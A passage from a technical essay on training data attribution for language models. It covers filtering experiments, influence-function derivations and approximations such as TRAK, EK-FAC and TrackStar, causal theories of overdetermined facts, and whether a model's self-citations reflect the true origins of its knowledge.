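A model could also have answered in Persian with knowledge it had gained in English. To control for this, Oji and colleagues looked at the facts that each model got wrong in English. The model trained without sentences naming both a fact's subject and its object got 30.1% of these facts right in Persian, compared with 32.1% for the model trained on the full corpus. The model trained without any sentence naming the subject got 24.4% right, almost the same as the English model's 24.1%. The sentences that the weaker filter left in therefore probably taught the model some facts.

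Oji and colleagues suggest that the model connects information across sentences. A biography might name Einstein in one sentence and state in the next that he died in Princeton. Neither sentence contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton", so a filter that looks for the pair would keep both sentences. The stricter filter would delete the first sentence, and the second would no longer identify who had died.

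The text that replaces the deleted sentences also affects the result. In another version, Oji and colleagues replaced the sentences that named a subject with neutral ones that kept the name but contained no useful information about the subject. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suspect that the neutral sentences weakened what the model had learned about the person in English, or that so much repetition harmed the model. An experimenter who replaced a cited document with filler could therefore mistake damage done by the filler for the effect of losing the document.

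### A correct citation to a document that made no difference

Suppose Yu and colleagues had also trained their model to cite its sources, and for one of the 50 facts it cited an example that states the fact. A scorer checking for support would mark the citation correct. Yet a model trained without any of the examples listed as stating the fact, including the cited one, would still have answered about three quarters of the 50 questions correctly. For most of these facts, then, the model could have answered without the cited example or any of the others listed.

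The same is true of the 61 facts that the filtered Common Corpus model kept and the 398 that the filtered Wikipedia model kept. The filter in those experiments removed sentences, not whole documents, so the model may still have learned a fact from other parts of the same document. But the removed sentences were the ones a reader would look for when checking a citation.

A citation can therefore be correct, in that the document supports the model's answer, even if retraining the model without that document wouldn't change the answer. The original model may still have learned something from the document, but the document isn't the causal origin on its own.

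The facts that disappeared after filtering don't support single citations either. The deleted text as a whole probably mattered, but each of these facts had at least ten sentences naming both entities, and the experiment removed them all at once. It therefore can't show which sentence or document made the difference, or whether any single one did.

### Paraphrases that escaped the filters

A defender of self-citation could reply that the filters may have missed some paraphrases. A fact that survived filtering could then still have come from documents that state it, and the results would reflect poor filtering more than anything about the model.

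There is good evidence that the filters leaked. Oji and colleagues' model still learned from text that their weaker filter left in. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of aliases may not cover every way of referring to an entity, and they kept many sentences that name only a very common entity. *LMEnt* (2025) found that tracking mentions of entities in the training data counts how often a fact appears more accurately than searching for strings does. A search for names can therefore miss some occurrences of a fact.

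The missed passages may not explain all the surviving knowledge. In *LMEnt*, a model with about a billion weights was more accurate on facts whose entities appeared together under their explicit names. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the sentences a name filter catches are at least as useful for learning as those it misses. Yu and colleagues also removed examples whose wording overlapped with the question and answer, using BM25, a standard search method. The removed examples included 76% of those listed as stating each fact, and many unlisted ones. Accuracy fell by 15 points, with a standard error of 5. The unlisted examples may account for some of the extra loss, but most of the facts survived this removal as well.

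To be sure that no paraphrase gets through, a developer would have to remove all names from the training data. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) does nearly this, replacing named people, places and events with placeholders before pretraining. It aims to produce a model that can't attach facts to particular names and has to rely on the documents in its prompt. This deals with paraphrases that still use a name, but it removes the evidence for every fact at once, so it can't show which document any one fact came from.

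Even if leaks explain every fact that survived, the reply supports only the general idea that models learn facts from text that states them. A self-citation is a narrower claim because it names a particular document. As with the bridge, naming one document doesn't identify the causal origin if the model could have learned the fact from another.

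## Influence estimates as a stand-in for retraining

Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so an influence estimate relies on a calculation on the finished model instead. It scores each training document by its estimated influence on a particular answer. If the scores are accurate enough, a developer could in principle check a self-citation by seeing whether the cited document scores near the top.

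### Deriving the formula

The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. The derivation below follows Sindlinger and colleagues.

Let L(z) be the model's loss on a document z, and L(q) its loss on a question q with its answer. The derivation starts by slightly reducing the document's weight in training rather than deleting it, because calculus works with small changes.

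1. Training minimises the average loss over n documents, so each document counts for 1/n. Add ε × L(z) to that average. If ε is zero, nothing changes. If ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels z completely.
2. At the lowest point of the average loss, the documents' gradients cancel out. A small change in ε upsets this balance, and the weights shift until the gradients cancel again. How far they shift depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, which the curvature matrix H (also called the Hessian) records. The shift per unit of ε is −H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z.
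3. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(q), the gradient of the loss on the question, gives the change in L(q) per unit of ε.
4. Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z:

influence of z on q = (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The score approximates how much the loss on the question would rise if the model were retrained without document z. A positive score means the document helped the model give the answer.

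The document gradient ∇L(z) measures how strongly training on the document would change each weight, and the query gradient ∇L(q) measures how strongly the answer depends on each weight. The raised T means that the formula multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so the score is high when the document strongly affects the weights that matter to the answer. The inverse curvature matrix H⁻¹ corrects for the other documents by shrinking the contribution of weights that many documents constrain and enlarging that of weights that few constrain.

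### A model with two weights

A toy model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and predicts numbers instead of words. Each of its ten training documents contains one number. The model predicts w₁ for eight of them and w₂ for the other two, and its loss is half the squared error. Training sets each weight to the average of the numbers in its documents, which here gives w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 3. For a query about the sum of the two weights, the model answers 7. The correct answer is 8, so the loss is 0.5 and the query gradient is (−1, −1).

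Eight of the ten documents depend on w₁ and two depend on w₂, so the curvature is 0.8 for w₁ and 0.2 for w₂. Document X, one of the eight, states 6. Document Y, one of the two, states 4, and the other states 2.

| | Document X | Document Y |
|---|---|---|
| Document gradient | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Multiplied by the query gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Divided by the curvature | 2.5 | 5 |
| Divided by n = 10 (the influence estimate) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
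| True rise in loss after retraining | 0.33 | 1.50 |

X matters twice as much as Y if we consider only the gradients. Accounting for curvature reverses the order, because seven other documents would keep w₁ close to 4 without X, while only one document besides Y constrains w₂. Retraining confirms the new order, but the estimate for Y is only a third of the true effect. The formula extrapolates from a tiny change, and removing Y is a large one because it takes away half the evidence for w₂.

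The estimate fails completely if Y is the only document that depends on w₂. Training then sets w₂ to exactly 4, the model makes no error on Y, and Y's gradient is zero, so its estimated influence is also zero. The formula can therefore miss a document that is the only source of something the model has learned.

Language models have a similar problem. As in the bridge example, a token the model already predicts confidently has a very small gradient, so a sentence the model has learned well may seem to have hardly any influence.

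### Assumptions that language models violate

The derivation assumes that training stopped at the lowest point of the loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Without that curvature, H may have no inverse. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Researchers can make H invertible, for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal, but the standard fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when experimenters reweighted or filtered the training data.

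The formula also uses only the final weights and ignores the path training took to reach them. Other methods follow that path step by step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods predict the effect of leaving one example out of a single update and then replaying the rest of training. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately.

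For GPT-2, the rank correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) between the estimated and true effects ranged from 0.37 to 0.48, depending on the learning rate. When Deng and colleagues changed the formula to follow AdamW's actual steps, the correlation rose to between 0.73 and 0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected formula gave a correlation of 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest.

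In two small image classifiers, the estimates were also worse for examples from early in training, because errors accumulate over every later step. If the same holds for large language models, estimates will be least reliable for documents used long before the end of training.

### Approximating the curvature

H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. The simplest method, gradient similarity, leaves H out and would wrongly rank X above Y in the two-weight model. Other methods replace H with something smaller.

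TRAK compresses each gradient by random projection, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. It then builds its curvature matrix from the products of the compressed gradients with themselves, so a direction counts as steep if many documents have large gradients along it. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues compressed each gradient from 130 million entries to 4,000.

EK-FAC simplifies the matrix instead. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature using two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. This treats the inputs and gradients as if they varied independently. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces a matrix of 10¹² entries with two matrices of 10⁶ entries each. An extra pass through the data then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction. K-FAC is the same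 method without that correction.

Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar for their work on influence and fact tracing. It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size during training, compresses the result to 65,536 numbers and estimates the curvature much as TRAK does. It also mixes in gradients from the test questions, so that whatever the questions have in common, such as their phrasing, counts for less. It then scales all gradients to the same length, which stops long passages with large gradients from dominating the ranking. After this scaling, the scores can rank documents but no longer estimate how much the loss would change if a document were missing.

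### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Earlier researchers had applied influence estimates only to small models, or to small samples of a corpus and fewer than a hundred answers. In October 2024, Chang and colleagues reported the first search of a full pretraining corpus for a model with billions of weights. Their model had 8 billion weights, and its corpus contained 160 billion tokens of English web text in 365 million passages. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. Their questions were 5,415 facts written as incomplete sentences, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:".

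The study measured support and influence separately. For support, another model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. The main score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 for a question if the first supporting passage ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on.

The tail-patch test measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the right answer changed. Each question's score was the average change over its ten highest-ranked passages.

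| Search method | Mean reciprocal rank | Supporting passage in top ten | Change in answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient similarity | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Although BM25 only matches words and does not use the model, it found supporting text far more often than TrackStar did. But the passages TrackStar chose had about two and a half times as much effect on the model's answer as those BM25 chose.

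A second experiment used 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia and a list of the sentences that state each fact. One training step on a listed sentence raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, less than the 0.90% from the sentences TrackStar scored highest. TRAK found almost none of the listed sentences, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.001. It had scored 0.401 when it searched only 300 sentences per question, so success on a small benchmark is weak evidence that a method can search a whole corpus.

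Some of the passages TrackStar selected look like real causes of the model's answer, even though a reader couldn't use them as citations. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was the biography of a professor with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other passages look like noise. For the fact that Cadillac originated in Detroit, the top passage was a podcast listing with no visible connection to Cadillac or Detroit.

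The tail-patch test measures how much training on a passage would change the model now, which may differ from how much the passage originally taught it. A passage that taught the model the Ellerholt Bridge's opening year early in training could have little effect if the model trained on it again, because the model already gives "1911" a high probability. The test also favors gradient-based methods, since a small training step on a passage changes the loss on a question roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. Even so, plain gradient similarity did badly because it often picked long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

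Chang and colleagues also compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights. TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher for larger models and for models trained on more text. The researchers conclude that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. Support and influence still differed in the largest model, though, and three sizes give little basis for predicting results in much larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study that used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

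### Sentences that name only one entity

A better test of influence estimates would start with text that the experimenter knows affected the model's answers. Sindlinger and colleagues had such text for the facts that their full model got right and their filtered model got wrong. They scored sentences for each fact by subtracting the influence on a wrong answer from the influence on the right one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences named both entities in the fact.

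On average, at most 35% did so for the model trained on Common Corpus and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model, with any of the three methods. For one grammatical pattern, sentences such as "There are few cars", the best score was 86%. The search for facts was also easier than searching the full corpus, because the pool contained every sentence that the filter had removed for the fact but only a sample of 5 million others. Relevant sentences therefore made up a larger share of the pool than of the corpus.

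With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a top sentence might mention Paris but not France. About 22% had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, as TrackStar does, which gives a name more weight in a very short sentence.

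These scores don't prove that the estimates are wrong. Sentences that name one entity may have helped, for instance by making its name a more likely answer. Oji and colleagues' retraining results also suggest that such sentences matter. Some of the facts may also have disappeared from the filtered model by chance, in which case the removed sentences shouldn't score highly. The experiment can't separate errors in the estimates from errors in the assumption that a model learns a fact from the sentences that state it.

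### A benchmark of fictitious facts

Yu and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity by inventing the facts. In their simplest task, each fact is a made-up function that always returns the same value. They added both the function and the value to Qwen3.5-4B's vocabulary as new tokens, so the model could learn the link only from their documents. For each of 50 functions, they had another model write between 1 and 50 documents, including tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. They then trained Qwen further and asked it for the functions' outputs in wording that none of these documents used.

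Their main measure is recall. For a function with 50 documents, this is the share of those documents that rank in the top 50 by score. The last column of the table shows the results after they changed how they compute the scores.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, changed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
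| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

With 50 documents per fact, TRAK scored close to the 0.02 expected from a random ranking, and TrackStar did poorly throughout. BM25 found every document because each function has a unique name. However, models given more documents per fact also saw each one less often. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw a lone document 200 times but each of 50 documents only four times. The influence on a fact may also be split among its documents, which could make each one harder to detect.

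To find out why the methods failed, Yu and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens. They compared the usual training loss for a token with probability p, −log p, with another loss, the negative log-odds, whose gradient points in the same direction:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The model often confidently predicts the tokens that state a well-learned fact, so these tokens contribute very little to the document's score. Averaging over the 200 to 300 tokens in a typical document makes their contribution even smaller. The lone document in the two-weight model had zero influence for much the same reason.

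Yu and colleagues therefore computed the gradients from the log-odds loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, EK-FAC and TrackStar found essentially all 50 documents per fact. In a harder version of the task, plain gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Selecting the top tokens alone raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

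The repair didn't work everywhere. Standard TRAK has no scores for single tokens, so only its loss could change, and its recall stayed at 0.07. The harder version added decoys, which are one-line documents that copy the question's wording and end in the same value but describe a different function. On this version, the repaired TrackStar averaged 0.13, while the repaired EK-FAC found nearly everything. In another task, the model learned rules for sorting objects into two queues by a single property. EK-FAC was again the best gradient-based method after the repair, but its average recall was only 0.55, up from 0.19.

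The repaired scores no longer follow from the derivation, which requires the gradient of the loss that training minimised. They may therefore be better at finding the documents from which the model learned a fact without being better estimates of the leave-one-out effect. They have some causal support, since in the earlier retraining experiment, removing examples selected using the repaired scores lowered accuracy more than removing examples selected using the original scores.

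### How far the methods agree

If different methods agreed on which documents mattered, that would be some reason to trust their ranking even without retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared twelve methods, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. The researchers further trained seven models on each of five tasks and had every method score 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and task.

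Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were almost uncorrelated. Even among gradient-based methods, adding a curvature correction could change the full ranking almost completely.

Schoenegger and Roth then tried an easier test. They took pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only between methods of the same kind. Across kinds, only word overlap paired with embeddings exceeded 65%. The test can also overstate agreement because it fits a separate prediction rule for each question. Two methods that rank documents in opposite orders can therefore score highly, as long as they do so consistently for that question.

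Most random documents are irrelevant to a given question, so disagreement about their order may matter little to someone who needs only the top few. The comparison also can't show which method is right, because it involved no retraining. But the choice of method clearly affects the result, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that best supports their claim. A company accused of relying on a particular book could report whichever score made the book look unimportant.

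### When a self-citation and an influence score disagree

One mismatch between a model's citation and an influence estimate can't show that the citation is post-rationalised. Suppose a model says that the Ellerholt Bridge opened in 1911 and cites "Valley Crossings", the label of page B, but an influence method gives B a low score and ranks page D first. The citation may be wrong about where the knowledge came from. But B may also score below D because the model learned B so well that B's gradient has nearly vanished, or because D is much shorter. Another influence method might rank B first.

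A mismatch means even less if the top-ranked document is a list of railway stations that opened in 1911. The list may have made "1911" a more likely answer to any question about an opening year, but it doesn't support the claim about the bridge and wouldn't be a good citation for it.

A match between the influence estimate and the citation does not confirm the citation either. Page B contains the bridge's name, and that alone could both raise the page's influence score and make the model produce the page's label.

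A developer can learn more from influence scores about many facts together than about one citation, if the method works on the model in question. The developer can test the method by removing the top-ranked documents, retraining the model, and checking that accuracy falls further than it does after removing other documents. The developer can then compare each cited document's score with the scores of uncited documents that state the same fact. Comparing it with the whole corpus would be misleading, because the cited document might score higher than irrelevant text simply by being relevant.

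If cited documents score no higher than uncited ones over hundreds of facts, the citations contain no information about influence that the method can detect, as the label hypothesis predicts. Consistently higher scores for the cited documents would support the origin hypothesis, but only if the developer computes the query gradient from the answer, "1911", without the citation. Otherwise page B could score highly just because it is the only page with the label "Valley Crossings".

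## Facts learned from many documents

A fact is overdetermined if several training documents would each have been enough to teach it. The opening year of the Ellerholt Bridge is overdetermined if the model could have learned it from any one of the four pages. Many familiar facts are probably overdetermined because so many documents state them. In the dataset that Yu and colleagues used, about 230 training examples stated each tested fact. A self-citation names one document, and it is hard to say what would make one document the right choice for an overdetermined fact.

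### When any one page is enough

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the model either knows the bridge's opening year or doesn't, and that it learns the year if the training data includes at least one of pages A, B, C and D. Let v be 1 if the model knows the year and 0 if it doesn't. The leave-one-out effect of page B is then:

v(A, B, C, D) − v(A, C, D) = 1 − 1 = 0

The effect of removing any one of the other pages is also 0. But removing all four has an effect of 1, so the sum of the leave-one-out effects, which is 0, doesn't account for anything the model learned from the pages. An experimenter could instead start with a model trained on none of the pages and add one. That effect is 1 for each page, so the four effects sum to 4, which is four times the effect of all the pages together.

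The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids both errors. A page's Shapley value is the average of what it contributes when the pages are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. B contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 otherwise. It comes first in 6 of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is 1/4. The other pages also get 1/4 each, so the shares add up to 1.

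Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove the same result for groups of any size. They study how to choose a few training examples from a large pool, and their simplest model divides the pool into groups of interchangeable examples. The learner makes an error of size ρ on a group's part of the task if it has no example from that group, and a single example removes this error. In a group of m ≥ 2 examples, each example has a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value of ρ/m.

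Bai and Zhi don't expect real data to fit these assumptions exactly. When they let the examples in a group vary a little, the first example reduced the error by 0.117 and a later one by 0.004, so the leave-one-out effects were tiny but not zero. Leave-one-out scores are still a poor guide to which examples a learner needs. In a test on artificial data, a simple classifier trained on the ten highest-scoring examples was 26% accurate, compared with 60% for one trained on ten random examples.

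Measuring Shapley values by retraining requires a separate training run for every subset of the documents. Four pages require 16 runs, even without repeats for different seeds. A fact with 230 supporting examples requires 2²³⁰ runs, or about 10⁶⁹. If the examples were interchangeable, 231 runs would be enough, because only the number of examples in each subset would matter, but there would also be no reason to cite one example rather than another.

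### When the model needs three pages

A model often needs more than one page to learn a fact. In the pretraining experiments by Chang, Park and colleagues, models built up knowledge over repeated exposures, partly forgetting what they learned from each one. A slightly more realistic model might therefore learn the year only if its training data includes at least three of the pages. The table compares this case with the earlier one, and with a case in which page A is missing from the training data.

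| | Four pages, one is enough | Four pages, three needed | Three pages, three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one page | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing two pages | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing all pages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of adding one page to none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each page | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

With four pages, neither the leave-one-out effect nor the Shapley value shows whether the model needs one page or three. A given page makes the difference when it comes first if one is enough, or third if three are needed, and either position occurs in a quarter of the orders. Distinguishing the two cases requires adding a single page to none or removing two of the four.

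The causal origin also becomes ambiguous. If one page is enough for the model to give the year, the smallest set whose removal prevents this is all four pages. If three pages are required, removing any two is enough to lose the year, so there are six such sets and no reason to prefer one. If three are required and A was never in the training data, removing B, C or D alone is enough. B's leave-one-out effect therefore rises from 0 to 1, even though B has not changed.

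The pages get equal shares only if they are equally useful. Suppose that page A appears three times in the training data, pages B, C and D appear once each, and the model needs any three exposures. A then makes the difference unless it is added last, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 3/4, and B, C and D get 1/12 each. But removing every copy of A still changes nothing, because the other three pages are enough, so A gets no credit if credit is measured by the effect of removing a page, which is also a reasonable measure.

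### But-for causes

Leave-one-out retraining applies what lawyers call a but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* quotes an early version, David Hume's definition of a cause: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The best-known modern version is the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory. Lewis later revised it substantially because of doubts about how it handled backup causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

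That revision, *Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000), separates two kinds of redundancy. In preemption, one candidate produced the effect and the other was only a backup. In other cases, the candidates have an equal claim to being causes. Lewis finds it unclear whether each of them is then a cause or neither is, though if neither is, the combination can still be one. But he rules out calling one a cause and the other not. The bridge pages have an equal claim in the simple model above, so by this reasoning a citation to B alone can't fully describe where the knowledge came from.

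Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, each page is a cause. Their example has two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest. In one version either match alone would burn down the forest, and in another it takes both. They count each match as a cause in both versions, because they allow the but-for test under changed circumstances. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first. They allow only changes that don't interfere with the process that actually led to the effect. By the same reasoning, B is a cause of the model's knowledge because that knowledge would have depended on B if the other pages had been missing.

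Halpern later proposed a stricter version, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts. Under this version, the test can hold other conditions fixed only as they actually were. The other pages were in the training data, so removing B alone can't make a difference, and the cause is all four pages together. If the model needs three of the four pages, each of the six pairs is a cause. This version therefore gives the same answer as retraining, with the same ambiguity.

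Legal theory has a less strict test, NESS, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with the structural definition. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. B passes in every column of the table. If one page is enough, B is sufficient by itself. If the model needs three, B, C and D are sufficient together, and each is necessary to that set.

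Causes can also come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the effect depended on that cause. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. For the bridge, B's degree is 1/4 if one page is enough, since the other three would have to be removed before B became decisive. If the model needs three of the four pages, removing one other page makes B decisive, so B's degree is 1/2. This measure distinguishes the two cases, which have the same Shapley value. But in the second case the four pages' degrees add up to 2, so they can't serve as shares of the credit.

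These definitions differ on whether B is a cause, part of a cause, or a cause to some degree. None counts B as a cause but not A, because nothing in the simple model distinguishes the two pages. Citing B alone as the origin is justified only if the pages differ in a way that affected how the language model learned the year.

### The first document that taught the fact

Training order might supply that difference. In a standard example of preemption, which Lewis discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's rock flies through where the bottle had been. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test, but most people would say that it broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. If the model was trained on page D first and learned the year from it, perhaps D is the real source and the other pages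 are only backups.

The comparison fails because a broken bottle stays broken, whereas a model can forget what it has learned, and later pages that state the same fact keep strengthening the model's knowledge of it. The comparison would work if training on D had taught the model the year completely and permanently, since the other pages would then have had nothing to add.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. The model trains on pages D, C, B and A, in that order. Its probability of "1911" starts at zero, and each page closes half the remaining gap to 1. In one version the probability doesn't fade, and in the other it falls by a fifth after each page, while the model trains on unrelated text. The table shows how much each page raises the probability when the model trains on it, and how much lower the final probability would be if that page were left out.

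| Page | Rise, no fading | Final loss if left out, no fading | Rise, with fading | Final loss if left out, with fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (first) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| A (last) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

D produces by far the largest rise. But without fading, leaving it out lowers the final result no more than leaving out any other page, because the later pages then have a larger gap to close. With fading, D matters least and the last page matters most. These numbers don't predict how a real model would behave, but they show that a model's final answer need not depend most on the document that produced the largest rise in its knowledge.

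Lewis's treatment of the bottle supports the same conclusion. He counts Suzy's throw as a cause because, without it, the bottle would have shattered slightly later or in a slightly different way. Similarly, D made the model learn the year earlier than it otherwise would have, so D is a cause of *when* the model first knew the year. But a user asks about an answer given long after training ended, when learning the year earlier may no longer matter. Lewis also says that if Billy's throw made about as much difference as Suzy's, it would be a joint cause and not a backup. By that standard, pages that keep strengthening the same knowledge are joint causes.

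The first document can explain what a model knew early in training. If the developers saved a checkpoint after training on D but before any of the other pages, and the checkpoint already knew the year, its knowledge came from D. After further training on C, B and A, the claim that the finished model's knowledge came from D is much weaker. Crediting a single page is also weak if the model needs three pages to learn the year, because the third page contributed no more than the two before it.

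Asymmetry can have sources other than timing. In another of Lewis's examples, a sergeant and a major shout the same order at the same moment. The soldiers advance because of the major's order, since they would follow the major if the two disagreed. A model might similarly learn more from an encyclopedia than from a forum post. An experimenter could test for this by giving the pages different years, retraining the model and seeing which year it repeats. If it always repeated the year from one page, whatever the order of training, that would be a reason to single that page out.

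### Estimating the effect of a group

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, question whether the effect of a single training example is always meaningful. Removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model by a statistically detectable amount, and some training methods guarantee that it won't change much. They propose dividing the data into groups and measuring the effect of removing each group. With k groups, this requires training k + 1 models instead of one per example plus the original, and more if training is repeated with different seeds.

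Influence estimates can avoid this retraining, but the usual way to score a group is to add up its members' scores. Ley and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which such sums correlated surprisingly well with the true effects, mostly in linear classifiers. But Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the sums overstate what a model gains from adding near-duplicates and understate what it loses from removing a group of them.

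Heo and colleagues correct the sum by adding a term for every pair of examples:

effect of removing a group = sum of individual influences + ½ × sum of pairwise interactions

Two examples interact strongly if they move the weights in directions that have a similar effect on the answer. Suppose four nearly identical pages each have an individual influence of 0.02, and every pair, including each page paired with itself, has an interaction of 0.01. The individual influences add up to 0.08. The estimate also includes half the sum of the interactions over all 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, which is another 0.08. The estimated effect of removing the group is therefore 0.16, twice the sum of the individual influences.

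In all six combinations of dataset and small model tested, from logistic regression to an image classifier, the correction ranked the effects of removing groups of similar examples more accurately than the simple sum did, improving rank correlation by up to 0.67. When used to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, it produced an average score of 66.9 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selection by simple influence scores. However, the Llama experiment did not test whether the correction accurately estimates the loss of a fact when a group of documents is removed.

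The correction can't solve the bridge problem if the model has learned the year so well that the pages' gradients are close to zero. The individual and pairwise terms both depend on those gradients, so the estimated group effect is also close to zero, even though retraining without all four pages would remove the fact.

In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score a set of examples by uncertainty instead of loss. Information loss is how much more uncertain a prediction becomes if the set is missing from the training data. Information gain is how much less uncertain it becomes if the model is trained on that set alone. They prefer to compute the gain because it doesn't require the rest of the training data. They show that the two measures are nearly equal when each example is a very noisy source of information.

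A fact is overdetermined when several documents could each teach it alone, so removing one of them loses little information. The same can happen when a number with a starting variance of 1 is estimated from four independent measurements. If each measurement has a noise variance of 0.01, one alone provides 2.31 nats (a unit of information), but removing one of the four loses only 0.14. If the noise variance is 100, the gain and the loss are both about 0.005. A clear statement of a bridge's opening year is more like the precise measurement. A set of documents chosen for its information gain may therefore be enough to teach the fact without being the set the model depended on.

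### A model built with removable sources

Developers could keep documents' contributions apart during training instead of estimating them afterwards. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (June 2026), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan designed such a model so that developers could remove a source without retraining. They divided some of the model's internal units, or neurons, into a shared backbone, which is active for every document, and a pool of "sinks". Each source also activates its own small selection of sinks, which a random number generator picks using the source's name as its seed.

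They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer they modified had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, and each article used 100 of the sink neurons. Two articles therefore share one or two sink neurons per layer on average. This overlap allows millions of sources to fit in one model.

Facts are divided between the sinks and the backbone during training, without labels saying which belong in the sinks. Training on any document changes the backbone, so other articles constantly interfere with what it learns from one article. The article's sink neurons face much less interference and learn its particular facts sooner. Once they predict a fact well, its gradient shrinks, and training does little to store it in the backbone too. Facts that many articles repeat, by contrast, accumulate in the backbone.

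To remove an article, the developer switches off its sink neurons and uses those of the most similar article instead. Ghosal and colleagues compared the result with a model retrained without the article, using questions with one correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answers had on average. They sorted the facts into three groups:

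- Shared facts appear in more than one article.
- Unique facts appear in one article, and the retrained model doesn't know them.
- Inferred facts also appear in only one article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway.

Switching off the article's sink neurons removed the facts found only in that article and left the shared and inferred facts largely intact, as retraining did. Ordinary methods for making a finished model forget an article damaged shared facts about as quickly as facts found only in that article.

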